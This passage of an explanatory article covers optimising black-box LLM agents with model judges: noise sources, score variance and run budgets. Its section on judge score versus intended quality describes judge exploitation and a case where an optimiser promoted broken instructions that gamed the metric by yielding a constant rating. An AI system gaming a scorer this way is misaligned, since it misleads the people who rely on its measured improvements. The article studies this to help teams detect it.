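# Optimising a black-box LLM agent with a model as judge, no gradients and noisy scores

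## What is being optimised, and what can the optimiser see?

A large language model (LLM) is a program that continues a text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. An LLM agent is an LLM plus the instructions, tools and control code that let it carry out a task in several steps. For example, a customer-service agent reads a complaint, looks up the order in a database, checks the refund policy and writes a reply. Developers can improve an agent by retraining the model or by changing the instructions, tools or code around it. With many of the strongest models they can only do the second, because the provider keeps the weights (the numbers that determine the model's behaviour) and sells access over the internet.

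Developers have mostly optimised agents by hand. *VeRO* (Ursekar, Shanker and colleagues, 2026), a study from the data company Scale AI, describes how they build an agent, read the records of its failures, adjust a prompt or a tool, and try again. An optimiser automates this routine, usually with a second language model that writes the adjustments. Each version the optimiser proposes is called a candidate, and the version currently kept is called the incumbent. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) reduces a large family of such systems to one shared step, in which the system suggests an edit, measures the edited version on a limited number of tasks, and adopts it only if it scores higher than the incumbent.

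### The parts that can change

The harness is everything around the model. It includes the instruction given to the model before every task; the tools, along with descriptions for the model of what each one does and how to call it; and the control code, which determines how often to call the model, when to retry and when to stop. *POLCA* (Ren, Xie and colleagues, 2026), which presents a method for optimising programs under noisy scores, uses the word "parameter" for whichever of these the programmer allows to be changed. A parameter may be a number, a sentence, a piece of code or the entire program. It is written θ, and a candidate is one value of θ.

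An optimiser needs limits on what it can change, or it will find shortcuts. Ursekar and colleagues fix the permitted models, interfaces and file access in advance, partly because an optimiser could otherwise "improve" an agent by switching it to a stronger model. Within those limits, the size of an edit is a poor guide to its effect. Wahi (2026) points out in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* that one added line in a prompt can change an agent's behaviour a good deal while a long addition does little. Reading an edit doesn't show how it will affect the model, so someone has to run the agent to find out.

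### The judge

A script can score some tasks. For example, it can run a program's tests, and unless the tests are flaky, the same program will get the same result every time. No script can decide whether a reply to an angry customer was accurate and polite, so for such work teams usually use a judge, a language model that reads another system's output and scores it. *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors* (2026) describes this as the most common design for automated evaluation and notes that teams choose prompts, agents and models by these scores.

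*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) reports on production systems in which each free-form case has a written assertion, and the case passes if the judge agrees that the output satisfies it. For a refund request, the assertion might be that the reply offers a refund only if the policy allows one. The judge may read only the final answer, or also the trace, which is the record of tool calls and intermediate steps that led to it. It can also return text with its score, such as an error message or a critique, as the scorer does in Ren and colleagues' set-up. The optimiser uses the score to choose which candidate to keep, and the proposing model can use the text to decide what to try next.

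### What the provider returns

The model inside the agent is a black box to the optimiser, which can send requests and read outputs, while the weights and internal computations stay with the provider. *Create a model response*, a page in OpenAI's API reference, describes requests that contain text, images or files and responses that contain text or structured data. A caller can also ask for log-probabilities, which express how likely the model considered each token it produced, and for reasoning tokens, the intermediate text that some models write before they answer. OpenAI returns the reasoning tokens in encrypted form.

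Even log-probabilities are not reliably available from one model to the next. OpenAI's *Create chat completion*, the page for an older interface, warns that support for parameters can differ by model, particularly among newer reasoning models. Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility* describes a layer that lets customers use Claude models through OpenAI's software. It labels the fields for log-probabilities "Ignored", along with the seed, a number that some systems accept to make random choices repeatable. The layer drops most unsupported fields without an error message, so a team could set a seed and wrongly believe that its runs were repeatable. Google's *Unlock Gemini's reasoning* announced log-probabilities for Gemini models, but a user of Google's developer forum later reported, in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models*, that Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3.6 Flash did not return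 them although 2.5 Flash did. That is one person's undated report and may describe a temporary fault.

When token probabilities are available, the optimiser gets more information from a judge that puts 98% on "pass" than from one that puts 55% on it, though both print the same word. But the probabilities describe only how the model responded to the instruction it was given, and the optimiser needs to know how it would respond to a different one.

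Only the agent's model is a black box. The harness runs on the developers' own machines, so they can log every tool call and intermediate message. Ursekar and colleagues use the term "observation interface" for the rules that determine which earlier versions the optimiser sees, whether it gets full traces or only summaries, and whether it gets scores for single tasks or only averages. Two optimisers with the same budget but different observation interfaces are therefore working on rather different problems.

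### Why there is no gradient

When engineers train a neural network, they have something better than trial and error. The network's behaviour depends on a long list of numbers, and its error on a task is a smooth function of them. The gradient is the list of slopes: for each number, how fast the error rises or falls as that number increases a little. One calculation backwards through the network yields all the slopes at once, and training then moves every number a small step downhill,

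$$\theta' = \theta - \alpha \, \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial \theta},$$

where $\mathcal{L}$ is the error and $\alpha$ the size of the step. Nobody has to test a million variations of the network to learn which way to go.

Calculating gradients requires the model's weights. With the weights, researchers can even compute gradients for a prompt by treating it as a list of numbers in the model's internal representation. *Textual Gradients are a Flawed Metaphor for Automatic Prompt Optimization* (Melcer, Chen and colleagues, 2025) observes that only gradient-free methods remain for closed models. Agents add further obstacles, because randomly sampled words, database lookups and a pass-or-fail verdict come between the instruction and the score, and none of these changes smoothly when the instruction does. The instruction is also made of discrete words, which can't be adjusted by small amounts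 as numbers can.

Several methods ask a language model how an answer should improve, then how the prompt should change to bring that about, and call the reply a textual gradient. Melcer and colleagues tested the analogy by giving such a method wrong reference answers. A real gradient computed from wrong answers would change the system in the wrong direction, but they found no significant loss of accuracy on three sets of hard questions. Their tests had reasonable power to detect only large effects, so they could have missed a smaller loss. They think the most likely explanation is that the feedback mostly improves formatting and general habits, such as reasoning step by step, and seldom draws on any particular question. Written criticism can still be useful, but unlike a gradient, it does not guarantee that a small enough step will help.

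### Search by trial

The argmax remains. Taken literally, it means finding the candidate with the highest value among all those permitted, but there are too many to list. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 100,000 to the power 200 possible instructions of exactly 200 tokens, a one followed by a thousand zeros. Nearly all of these are gibberish, and Zhu, Smyth and colleagues (2026), whose system *SAGE* searches for better prompts, stress that no method works at that level. Practical methods move among coherent instructions, where similar wording tends to give similar results. Ren and colleagues add a less obvious difficulty, which is that a candidate does not exist until the proposing model writes it, and what the model writes depends on the examples, scores and criticism it has just been given. In the textbook problem of choosing among slot machines with unknown payouts, by contrast,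 the gambler can see all the machines from the start.

The optimiser proposes a text, runs the agent with it, looks at the score and proposes another. Each trial is expensive because it means running the agent on many tasks and paying for the judge's verdicts. Ursekar and colleagues allowed their optimisers eight full evaluations per optimisation run.

### The judge score and the intended quality

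The quantity that the search tries to raise is the expected judge score of a candidate,

$$\mu(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,\omega)}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim P_\theta(x)}\; \mathbb{E}_{\text{verdict}}\big[\, s(x, \omega, y) \,\big].$$

Here $x$ is a task and $\omega$ whatever the judge knows about it, such as a reference answer; $y$ is what the agent $P_\theta$ produces in one run; and $s$ is the score. The sign $\mathbb{E}$ stands for an average over endlessly many draws. The formula contains three of them because chance enters in three places: which tasks come up, what the agent happens to do on a given task, and what the judge happens to decide about a given output. Ren and colleagues define μ(θ) in this way but leave the average over verdicts implicit, while Ursekar and colleagues name all three sources and add the budget. In their version the aim is

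$$\theta^* = \arg\max_{\theta \in \Theta} \mu(\theta) \quad \text{with at most } B \text{ evaluations},$$

with Θ the set of permitted candidates. They call the exact optimum intractable and settle for lift, the improvement over the agent they started with.

No team ever observes μ(θ). It observes the mean of a finite number of scores, $\hat\mu(\theta)$, and picks the candidate for which that mean is highest. Nor is μ(θ) what the team ultimately cares about. Wahi separates the reward that an optimiser uses from the reward that its developers intend, and writes the expected value of the latter as $J$. In the notation used here,

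$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,\omega)}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim P_\theta(x)}\big[\, R(x, y) \,\big],$$

where $R$ is the score that an output deserves. J is an idealisation. Expert reviewers or independently written tests can approximate it, and they make mistakes as well.

Suppose μ and J are on the same scale, and write $b(\theta) = \mu(\theta) - J(\theta)$ for the gap. The difference between a candidate θ′ and the incumbent θ then splits in two:

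$$\mu(\theta') - \mu(\theta) = \big[J(\theta') - J(\theta)\big] + \big[b(\theta') - b(\theta)\big].$$

A judge that scores every candidate ten points too high doesn't affect which one is chosen, because the error cancels when scores are compared. But a judge that scores long replies five points higher than equally good short ones can favour a worse candidate. If a rewrite makes the replies longer and the service two points worse, its expected score rises by three points.

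The gap can also arise in the software that handles a model's answers. One system in Wahi's field report rated software quality from 1 to 5, and an optimiser rewrote its instructions to bring the ratings closer to a set of reference ratings. One candidate replaced the scoring guide with a placeholder string. Without a guide, the rating model returned loose prose, and the software that read its answers found no ratings and entered a 3 every time without reporting a problem. A constant 3 was closer to the reference average than the original mix of 4s and 5s, so the mean error fell from 0.96 to 0.92 and the optimiser promoted the broken instructions. More runs would not have exposed the mistake, because the broken version did score better on the chosen measure.

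The highest measured score can mislead in four ways:

- Noise is the variation between tasks, runs and verdicts, which can put the worse of two candidates ahead by chance and which averages out as measurements accumulate.
- Judge bias is error that the judge repeats however often the team asks, such as a preference for long replies.
- The winner's curse is the tendency of the best of several noisy scores to contain good luck, so that it overstates the candidate's real level even when the judge has no faults.
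- Judge exploitation is a rise in the score that comes from the judge's errors and not from better work, and repeated selection favours it because the candidates that benefit from those errors are the ones it keeps.

Noise and the winner's curse make $\hat\mu$ differ from μ, and paying for more measurements can reduce this gap. Judge bias and judge exploitation make μ differ from J. Spending more on the same judge doesn't reduce that second gap, because it only makes the estimate of μ more precise.

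### An invented example

Later calculations reuse the made-up numbers in this example. A company runs a customer-service agent that passes 60% of its tasks with the current instruction. A rewritten instruction would raise that to 64%. One judged run, meaning one attempt by the agent at one task plus the verdict, costs $0.50. For now the judge is assumed to be perfect, so μ and J are the same and only noise and the winner's curse can do harm.

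The two versions do not pass the same tasks. If the company ran each version once on every one of a very large number of tasks, it would find these shares:

| | Rewrite passes | Rewrite fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current instruction passes | 52% | 8% | 60% |
| Current instruction fails | 12% | 28% | 40% |
| Total | 64% | 36% | 100% |

The rewrite wins 12% of tasks and loses 8%, a gain of four points. On the other 80%, both versions pass or both fail, so those tasks contribute nothing to the measured difference. Hu and Tang make the general point that only the items on which two versions disagree count. If $q$ is the share of disagreements and Δ the true gain, the paired difference on a single task has variance $q - \Delta^2$, here 0.20 − 0.0016, or about 0.198. In their experiments, in which small models rewrote instructions for sorting questions, classifying bank enquiries and solving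 school mathematics, this variance ranged from roughly 0.03 to 0.2. The invented company's variance is therefore near the top of a realistic range, which seems fair for an agent that works in several steps.

The company pays $1 to compare the two versions on one task, because each comparison takes two runs. Comparing them on 100 tasks costs $100 and gives, on average, 12 wins for the rewrite, 8 losses and 80 ties.

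## Why does the same agent score differently from one run to the next?

The invented company could run its current instruction twice on the same 100 tasks, with nothing edited in between, and see 60 passes the first time and 56 the second. Such a difference comes partly from the model, partly from the provider's servers, and partly from the databases and documents the agent consults. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) describes an agent as a cycle. It starts from a state, which includes the customer's goal, the conversation so far, any retrieved documents and the condition of the outside world. The model writes an output, the control code turns that output into an action such as a database lookup, and the result becomes part of the next state. A change at any point therefore alters the input to every later step.

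### Sampling

For each token in its vocabulary, a language model computes a score called a logit. The serving software converts the logits into probabilities and draws the next token at random. A setting called the temperature, $T$, controls how often the draw departs from the highest-scoring token. If $z_i$ is the logit of token $i$, the probability of drawing it, in the standard form that Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, give, is

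$$P(i, T) = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}.$$

Suppose a complaint has just arrived and the agent's next token could be any of three, each starting a different action. The token for looking up the order has a logit of 2, the one for asking the customer a question has 1, and the one for passing the case to a human has 0. At a temperature of 1, their probabilities are about 67%, 24% and 9%. At 0.5 they are 86.7%, 11.7% and 1.6%, and at 0.2 the probability of the lookup is 99.3%. Lower temperatures make runs more alike, though at 0.2 the agent would still choose another action about once in 150 complaints.

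The draw comes from a pseudo-random number generator, a program whose seed determines its whole sequence of numbers. Hydari and Iqbal point out that the same seed gives the same text if the weights, input, decoding method and numerical conditions are also the same. Setting a seed helps only if the provider uses it.

An average score can hide much of this variation. Pinhanez, Cavalin and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs*, asked models the same multiple-choice questions ten times and called an answer consistent if the model gave it at least nine times. At a temperature of 1, the base 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 was consistent on only 11% of the questions. Yet its overall accuracy stayed close to 43%, with a standard deviation of 0.6 points between repetitions, because gains and losses on single questions nearly cancelled. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model was consistent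 on 94% of questions. The models gave one-letter answers and had no tools, so these percentages don't carry over to agents. Gains and losses also cancel in agent scores, but this takes many tasks, and they cancel little when an optimiser tests each candidate on 20.

### Temperature zero on a shared server

As the temperature approaches zero, the formula puts all the probability on the token with the highest logit. At zero, the software always picks that token, which removes the randomness from sampling. The same request still often produces different text on a shared server, because the logits change slightly between requests.

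Computers store most numbers with a limited count of digits, in a format called floating point, and round after each addition. The order of the additions then matters. A post on OpenAI's developer forum, *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, gives a case with three numbers:

$$(0.1 + 10^{20}) - 10^{20} = 0, \qquad 0.1 + (10^{20} - 10^{20}) = 0.1.$$

In the first sum, 0.1 is lost to rounding because the number it is added to is so large. In the second, the huge numbers cancel before 0.1 is added. The rounding differences inside a language model are far smaller, but producing one answer involves an enormous number of additions.

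Horace He and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab concluded in September 2025 that runs differ mainly because the load on the server varies, and with it the batch size (quoted in Willison, 2025). According to the forum post's summary, they also found that a more common explanation is real but not the main cause: a graphics processor (GPU) performs many additions in parallel and combines them in whatever order they finish.

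A batch is the group of requests that a server processes together to save time. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) explains that a different batch size can lead the software to split a long sum into different blocks and so add the same numbers in a different order, which can change the rounding. Identical batches would usually give identical results, but a customer controls only one request in the batch, and the rest come from other customers. In *the hidden math bug that makes ai unpredictable*, msuiche describes a test in which Thinking Machines sent one request 1,000 times to a Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters. It received 80 different answers, all of which agreed for the first 102 tokens.

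A near-tie between two possible next tokens would explain why runs agree for a hundred tokens and then diverge. *Stochastic CHAOS* (Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of the unfinished sentence "The recipe calls for sugar, flour, and". If the model gives "eggs" a probability of 0.500 and "butter" 0.499, greedy decoding picks "eggs". A tiny change in rounding can put "butter" ahead, and the rest of the recipe then follows from "butter".

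Most tokens are safe because the noise barely moves a probability near 0 or 1. At a temperature of 1, a small change $\delta$ in one token's logit moves its probability $p$ by about $p(1-p)\,\delta$. For a change of 0.01, that is 0.0025 when $p$ is 0.5 and only 0.0001 when $p$ is 0.99. Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026) observed the same pattern in *Beyond Reproducibility* when they put a test question in a batch with other random questions, repeated this 50 times, and recorded the token probabilities for as long as the texts still agreed. Across four models and four kinds of processor, the probabilities varied noticeably between about 0.1 and 0.9 and hardly at all near 0 or 1. Larger batches increased the variation, but larger models within one family did not. The effect on any one token is small, but an agent may write thousands of tokens in a run, and two runs diverge the first time the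 noise reverses a near-tie between candidate tokens. Above temperature zero, the same noise also slightly shifts the probabilities from which each token is drawn.

Engineers can remove the dependence on batch size by making the software add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, a property called batch invariance. According to *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026), Thinking Machines obtained identical output in 1,000 repeated runs this way, but the server's throughput fell by about 61.5%. The open-source serving program SGLang later reduced the loss to about 34%. On a shared server, the slowdown also affects other customers. *LLM-42* (2026) reports that a single request for deterministic output forced a whole batch through the slower code, cutting throughput by 56%, and suggests this may be why providers mostly keep such modes for debugging. A team that rents its model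 can't install the fix itself.

Batch invariance also has to cover requests that run alone. Servers often save the calculations for the opening of a prompt, such as an agent's long instruction, and reuse them when the next request begins in the same way. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) tested this by sending requests one at a time. Reusing the saved opening still changed some answers, because it changed how many tokens the server processed in one pass. The paper also cites earlier measurements in which benchmark scores shifted by up to 16.6 points when only the serving software changed. A difference of that size would be large enough to hide most improvements to a prompt, so a team that switches providers should measure its incumbent again, even if it keeps the same open model.

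### Routing and unannounced changes

A large provider runs many copies of a model and sends each request to whichever machine has room. Chauvin and colleagues note that successive requests are likely to reach different GPUs, which round numbers differently if their hardware or software differs. They sent the letter "x" to GPT-4.1 repeatedly over two weeks and saw the log-probability of each candidate next token fluctuate around a steady average.

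That average can also shift if a provider updates the model behind an unchanged name, compresses it to save money or installs new serving software. To detect such changes, Chauvin and colleagues sent the same one-letter prompt every hour for more than four months to 189 endpoints (a particular model at a particular provider). They compared the average log-probabilities in neighbouring windows of 24 requests and flagged a change only when the difference was both large in itself and at least 12 standard deviations above what was usual for that endpoint. They found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in open-weight models, whose users might expect more stability because the weights are public.

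These were suspicions, since no provider confirmed a particular change. Two companies replied that they could not share details, and one of them, Nebius AI, added that it makes changes regularly. The method can't distinguish a new model from new serving software, and it only works where the provider returns log-probabilities. That was true of 23% of the endpoints reachable through OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many providers. The method detected no changes on the 19 OpenAI endpoints, but they were observed for a combined 6.9 endpoint-years. If changes occur independently, a true rate of 0.4 per endpoint per year could still produce none.

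Overall, endpoints changed an average of 0.86 times per year, which gives each one about a 3% chance of changing in any two weeks. If a two-week optimisation uses separate endpoints for the agent, the judge and the model that proposes candidates, the chance that at least one changes is about 10%.

Such a change can bias a comparison. Suppose the company tests its current instruction in the first week and the rewrite in the second, and in between the provider makes a change that adds three points to both. If the rewrite's true gain is four points, the company will measure seven on average, however many runs it adds in the second week. If it instead runs both versions on each task within the same hour, the change affects both scores equally and cancels out of the comparison. This requires no extra runs, and it fails only when the change helps one version more than the other.

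### Tools, retrieval and simulated users

Everything so far would vary even if the agent only wrote text. Most agents also act on systems outside the model, and Hydari and Iqbal write what comes back as

$$O_r = \mathcal{E}(A_r;\, E_r),$$

where $A_r$ is the action at step $r$, $E_r$ the condition of the outside world at that moment and $O_r$ the observation returned to the agent. No seed can hold $E_r$ still. Two runs can take exactly the same action and receive different answers.

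Web search results can change between runs because search engines add pages and reorder results all the time. An agent usually passes only the first few results to the model, so one new page can push out the useful one. The company's own documents change as well. If someone shortens the refund period from 30 days to 14, runs before and after that edit are attempts at different tasks. If the judge's reference answer is still based on the old policy, an agent that reads the new one correctly will fail.

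Many agents find documents by meaning. The software converts the query and each passage into lists of numbers, then returns the passages whose numbers are closest to the query's. Checking every passage is slow in a large collection, so databases commonly use an approximate nearest-neighbour index, which searches only the promising parts and occasionally misses a close match. An unchanged index usually returns the same results for the same query. But building some widely used kinds involves random choices, and rebuilding one or adding documents can change which passages it finds. The agent may also word its query differently on each run.

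A near-tie at the cut-off then has the same effect as a near-tie between tokens. If the agent reads only the top five passages, and the fifth and sixth have similarity scores of 0.8312 and 0.8311, a tiny change can swap them. If the dropped passage contains the exception for damaged goods, the agent will refuse a refund it should grant.

Timeouts depend on how busy a system is. The control code may wait ten seconds for the order database and then retry, continue without the record or pass the case to a human. If 1% of calls time out and a run makes 15 calls, about 14% of runs ($1 - 0.99^{15}$) will have at least one timeout. Rate limits, which cap a customer's requests per minute, have a similar effect. When Chauvin and colleagues sent a single short prompt to 813 endpoints on OpenRouter, only 710 returned a correct response, and many of the errors came from rate limits. A team that tests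 eight candidates at once may hit limits that the deployed agent never would. The candidates that make the most calls are then affected most, which looks like a fault in their instructions.

Timeouts, rate limits and edits also affect many tasks at once. If the order database is slow for an hour, it could affect every run in that hour, and adding more tasks in the same hour won't average out the effect. The team has to repeat the test at another time.

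Developers often test conversational agents with a second language model playing the customer, because hiring people for every run would cost too much. This simulated user receives a description of its role, such as an impatient buyer whose parcel arrived broken, and answers the agent's messages. Its replies can vary between runs because the same sampling, batching and model changes affect it as affect the agent. It may give the order number in its first message in one run and wait to be asked in the next, so an agent that forgets to ask will pass the first run and fail the second. Developers can script the user's opening message, but its later replies have to respond to what the agent says.

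### How small differences grow

When an agent repeats a task, suppose it repeats each step with probability $r$ so long as everything before was the same. Over $n$ steps, the chance that it follows the same path throughout is $r^n$. With 20 steps and $r = 0.98$,

$$0.98^{20} \approx 0.67,$$

so about a third of the runs leave the path somewhere. With 50 steps, only 36% stay on it. To keep 90% of the 20-step runs together, each step would have to repeat about 99.5% of the time.

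*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) traces how two runs of the same agent diverged at temperature zero. The task was to add a feature to Django, a toolkit for building websites. The model's reasoning was identical for 93 tokens, but the 94th was "search" in one run and "check" in the other. The "search" run then looked inside a single file and later inserted its code in the wrong place. The "check" run searched the whole directory, examined the surrounding code and solved the task.

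Most splits do less harm, since two runs may look up an order and a policy in opposite sequence and still write the same reply. The 67% is therefore how often the path repeats, and the share of runs with the same result is normally higher. The calculation also treats every step as equally likely to cause a split, but in practice a few open decisions probably cause most of them.

Runs still diverge when the temperature is set to zero, but later. In tests by Bjarnason and colleagues, the median position of the first difference moved from token 5 to token 56 for one model and from token 9 to token 32 for another, both still very near the start of a run.

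### How large the spread is

Bjarnason and colleagues tested agents on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, in which an agent must fix a real bug in a software project and automated tests check the fix. They combined three models, two sets of control code and two temperature settings, and ran each of the 12 combinations on the full benchmark ten times, for a total of 60,000 task attempts. The gap between a combination's best and worst scores ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 points, and the standard deviation from 0.7 to 1.8 points. Setting the temperature to zero did not reliably reduce the standard deviation, which rose from 0.7 to 1.2 points for one pairing of model and control code.

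Scores vary partly because an agent can solve a task on one attempt and fail it on the next. One agent solved 34.4% of the tasks on an average attempt. Given five attempts at each task, it solved 52.9% at least once but only 15.5% all five times. Its results were therefore mixed on more than a third of the tasks, and whether a single run solved one of them was partly luck.

*WatchPoint* (2026), a study of agents that build websites, also tested run-to-run variation by accident. It compared an agent working alone with one that received comments from a simulated user, but the comments came only after the first attempt had failed, so the first attempts should have matched. At temperature zero, 113 of 980 tasks (11.5%) nevertheless passed in one condition and failed in the other, as did 104 of 820 (12.7%) with another model.

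A flip rate can be turned into an expected spread. If the agent passes a task with probability $p$, two runs disagree with probability $2p(1-p)$, which is twice the variance of a single result. A flip rate of 11.5% thus implies an average variance of 0.0575 per task. If the tasks are independent, the standard deviation of a score on $N$ of them is

$$\sqrt{0.0575 / N},$$

which is 1.1 points for 500 tasks, within the range that Bjarnason and colleagues measured on a different benchmark. For 100 tasks it is 2.4 points. At that rate, the company's fall from 60 passes to 56 would be unremarkable.

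The company's current and rewritten instructions give different results on 20% of tasks. If its agent flips as often as the one in *WatchPoint*, running the current instruction twice would give different results on 11.5% of tasks. More than half of the wins and losses that the company attributes to the rewrite could therefore be run-to-run variation.

All of these tasks were scored pass or fail, but Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026), in *Identical Runs, Different Results*, used a continuous score. Their agents improved a program that predicts late flights, and the score was the chance that the finished program ranks a late flight above a punctual one. They tested six pairings of an agent with a model, 52 times each. The typical standard deviation between runs of one pairing was 0.0107, larger than the 0.0095 gap between the best and worst pairings' averages. When they compared two agents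 on the same model by averaging three runs of each, the weaker agent scored higher in 28% to 44% of all possible selections of runs.

Their agents worked in closed containers with the same data and no network access except to the model, so live search and edited documents could not have caused the variation. Retraining a finished program changed its score by only about 0.0002, which rules out the scoring as the main source. The rest came from the model, its servers and the way each run developed. An agent that depends on live tools is also affected by changes in the outside world, so closed benchmarks probably understate how much its scores vary.

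### What controls remove

Teams have several ways to hold conditions still:

| Control | Variation it removes | Variation it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Pinned model version | Announced updates | Unannounced changes to the model or servers |
| Temperature zero | The random draw of tokens | Near-ties that flip with rounding |
| Seed, if the provider honours it | Differences in the random draw | Rounding, routing and tools |
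| Batch-invariant serving | The influence of other requests | Tools and model changes |
| Recorded tool responses | Different answers to the same call | Calls that nobody recorded |
| Frozen documents and index | Edits, additions and rebuilds | Differently worded queries |
| Alternating the versions | Drift that affects both equally | Ordinary variation between runs |

A team has to trust the provider to honour a version name and a seed, though Joshi and colleagues describe a partial check. OpenAI returns a system fingerprint, a code that identifies the serving configuration, and a team can store it with every score and discard comparisons between scores whose fingerprints differ. OpenAI describes its seeded output as only "mostly consistent". For tools, Hydari and Iqbal recommend snapshots, stand-ins and recorded outputs, and for retrieval they suggest saving the text that the model received.

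Record and replay is a good way to find out where variation between runs comes from. A small program sits between the agent and its tools. During a first run, it saves each call, with its arguments, and the response. In later runs, it looks for a matching call and returns the saved response without contacting the real tool. If the agent still behaves differently on the same task, the cause is the model or its servers.

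Replay suits an optimiser less well. A new candidate is supposed to behave differently, and when it looks up something the old version never did, there is no saved response. The program can then report an error, which penalises the candidate for trying something new, or call the live tool, which brings back the variation. Replay also has trouble with tools that change data, because the same balance lookup must return different amounts before and after a refund. A sandbox avoids both problems because it is a working copy of the database and documents, which the team resets before each run. It takes more effort to build, and somebody has to keep it consistent with the real system.

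### The objection to freezing everything

The deployed agent will face slow databases, edited policies and customers who leave out their order number. If the recorded tools never time out, how well a candidate handles timeouts has no effect on its score. The optimiser may then discard a sensible retry rule because it makes the instruction longer without raising the score.

Joshi and colleagues also argue against deterministic model output. They argue that a single fixed answer per question underestimates both what a model can do and how easily it fails, since rare failures appear only in repeated samples. A team tuning an agent doesn't need to settle their wider claims that determinism harms reasoning and safety. Results from Bjarnason and colleagues support the narrower point. With their simpler control code, one model solved 31.4% of tasks at its recommended temperature of 1 and 20.4% at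 zero, while for another model temperature made no significant difference. A team that optimises at zero and deploys at 1 may be choosing instructions for a noticeably different agent.

Freezing the search results also turns noise into bias. If the saved results for one task happen to favour the rewrite, they favour it in every run, so repeated runs give consistent scores that all contain the same error. With live search, that luck would vary between runs and average out.

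The objection is strongest against using only one frozen copy. The company could keep several snapshots from different days, add timeouts at the rate seen in its production logs, and use a varied set of simulated customers. If it tests both instructions with the same snapshots and planned failures, those conditions will match across the comparison and still resemble what the deployed agent will encounter. The company will still need repeated runs to account for the model's own variation.

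## How many runs does a fair comparison need?

To get a more precise score, a team can add tasks, run the agent more times on each task, or collect more verdicts from the judge on each run. Each option reduces a different part of the noise and costs a different amount.

### Where the error in a mean score comes from

Take verdict $k$ on run $j$ of task $i$, and write its score as

$$s_{ijk} = \mu + t_i + u_{ij} + v_{ijk}.$$

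Here μ is the candidate's expected judge score, $t_i$ is how much easier or harder than average the task is, $u_{ij}$ is the luck of that run, and $v_{ijk}$ is the luck of that verdict. The last three average zero and have variances $\sigma_T^2$, $\sigma_R^2$ and $\sigma_J^2$. With $n$ tasks, $r$ runs per task and $m$ verdicts per run, the mean score contains $n$ draws of $t$, $nr$ draws of $u$ and $nrm$ draws of $v$. The variance of an average of independent draws is the variance of one draw divided by their number, so

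$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat\mu) = \frac{\sigma_T^2}{n} + \frac{\sigma_R^2}{nr} + \frac{\sigma_J^2}{nrm}.$$

Miller (2024, *Adding Error Bars to Evals*) derives the first two terms by treating the questions in a test as a random sample from an unlimited pool of similar ones. The verdict term follows the same way. The square root of the total is the standard error, the typical distance between the measured score and μ. Adding tasks reduces all three terms, but adding runs or verdicts cannot bring the variance below $\sigma_T^2/n$.

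Suppose for a moment that the invented company's judge is noisy, and that the variances are 0.16 for tasks, 0.06 for runs and 0.02 for verdicts. They add up to 0.24, the variance of any pass-or-fail score with a 60% pass rate (0.6 × 0.4). Doubling each quantity in turn gives:

| Design | Variance | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 100 tasks, 1 run, 1 verdict | 0.0024 | 4.9 points |
| 200 tasks, 1 run, 1 verdict | 0.0012 | 3.5 points |
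| 100 tasks, 2 runs, 1 verdict | 0.0020 | 4.5 points |
| 100 tasks, 1 run, 2 verdicts | 0.0023 | 4.8 points |

New tasks are the best purchase if the company can take them from its logs at no cost. Often somebody has to write the complaint, set up the order in a test database and decide what a good reply would contain. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, derive the number of runs per task that gives the most precision for the money:

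$$r^* = \sqrt{\frac{\sigma_R^2}{\sigma_T^2}\cdot\frac{c_{\text{task}}}{c_{\text{run}}}}.$$

They scored programs with automated tests, so they had no separate term for verdict variance. With one verdict per run, the company can add the verdict variance to the run variance, for a total of 0.08. If a new task costs $10 to write and a judged run costs $0.50, $r^*$ is $\sqrt{0.5 \times 20}$, or about 3.

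A second verdict reduces the variance by only 4%, but it can still be worth buying if the price is low. *LLM-as-Judge on a Budget* (Saha, Wagde and Kveton, 2026) puts the price of a verdict at one cent or less. At one cent, second verdicts on 100 runs cost $1, and spending that dollar on runs of two extra free tasks would reduce the variance by only 2%. At ten cents, which is plausible for a strong judge reading a long trace, the second verdicts cost $10, and spending that on runs of 20 extra tasks would reduce the variance by 17%.

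*Office Comprehension Benchmark* (Shaik, Gomes and colleagues, 2026) measured run noise and judge noise for three chat products that answer questions about office documents. It collected three responses from each product to each of 120 questions and graded every response three times. The overall score had a standard deviation of 0.25 to 0.45 points between sets of responses, and 0.15 to 0.18 points between gradings of the same responses. The paper concluded that new responses are a better use of the budget than more gradings. Three sets per product give only a rough estimate of the standard deviation. Each grading was also already a majority vote of three judge models, so a single judge would probably be noisier.

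Repeating the same judge also doesn't remove any error caused by the choice of judge. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) adds variance terms for the choice of judge and the wording of its prompt, which shrink only when a team averages over several judges or wordings. For a test of 141 responses to safety-related prompts, Messing projected the standard error of 360 evaluation designs. Using three judges and three wordings cut the projected error by 49%, with nine times as many judge calls as one of each. Increasing to five wordings and eight repeats of every call took 120 times as many calls as the original and cut the error by only another 5%. These figures are for a single system's score. When a team compares two versions, a judge's harshness cancels out if it applies equally to both, and the remaining error comes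 from judges disagreeing about which version is better.

### Comparing two versions on the same tasks

Some complaints are hard under any instruction. If the company tests each instruction on its own random set of complaints, one instruction may get more of the hard ones. Testing both on the same complaints removes that luck without adding runs.

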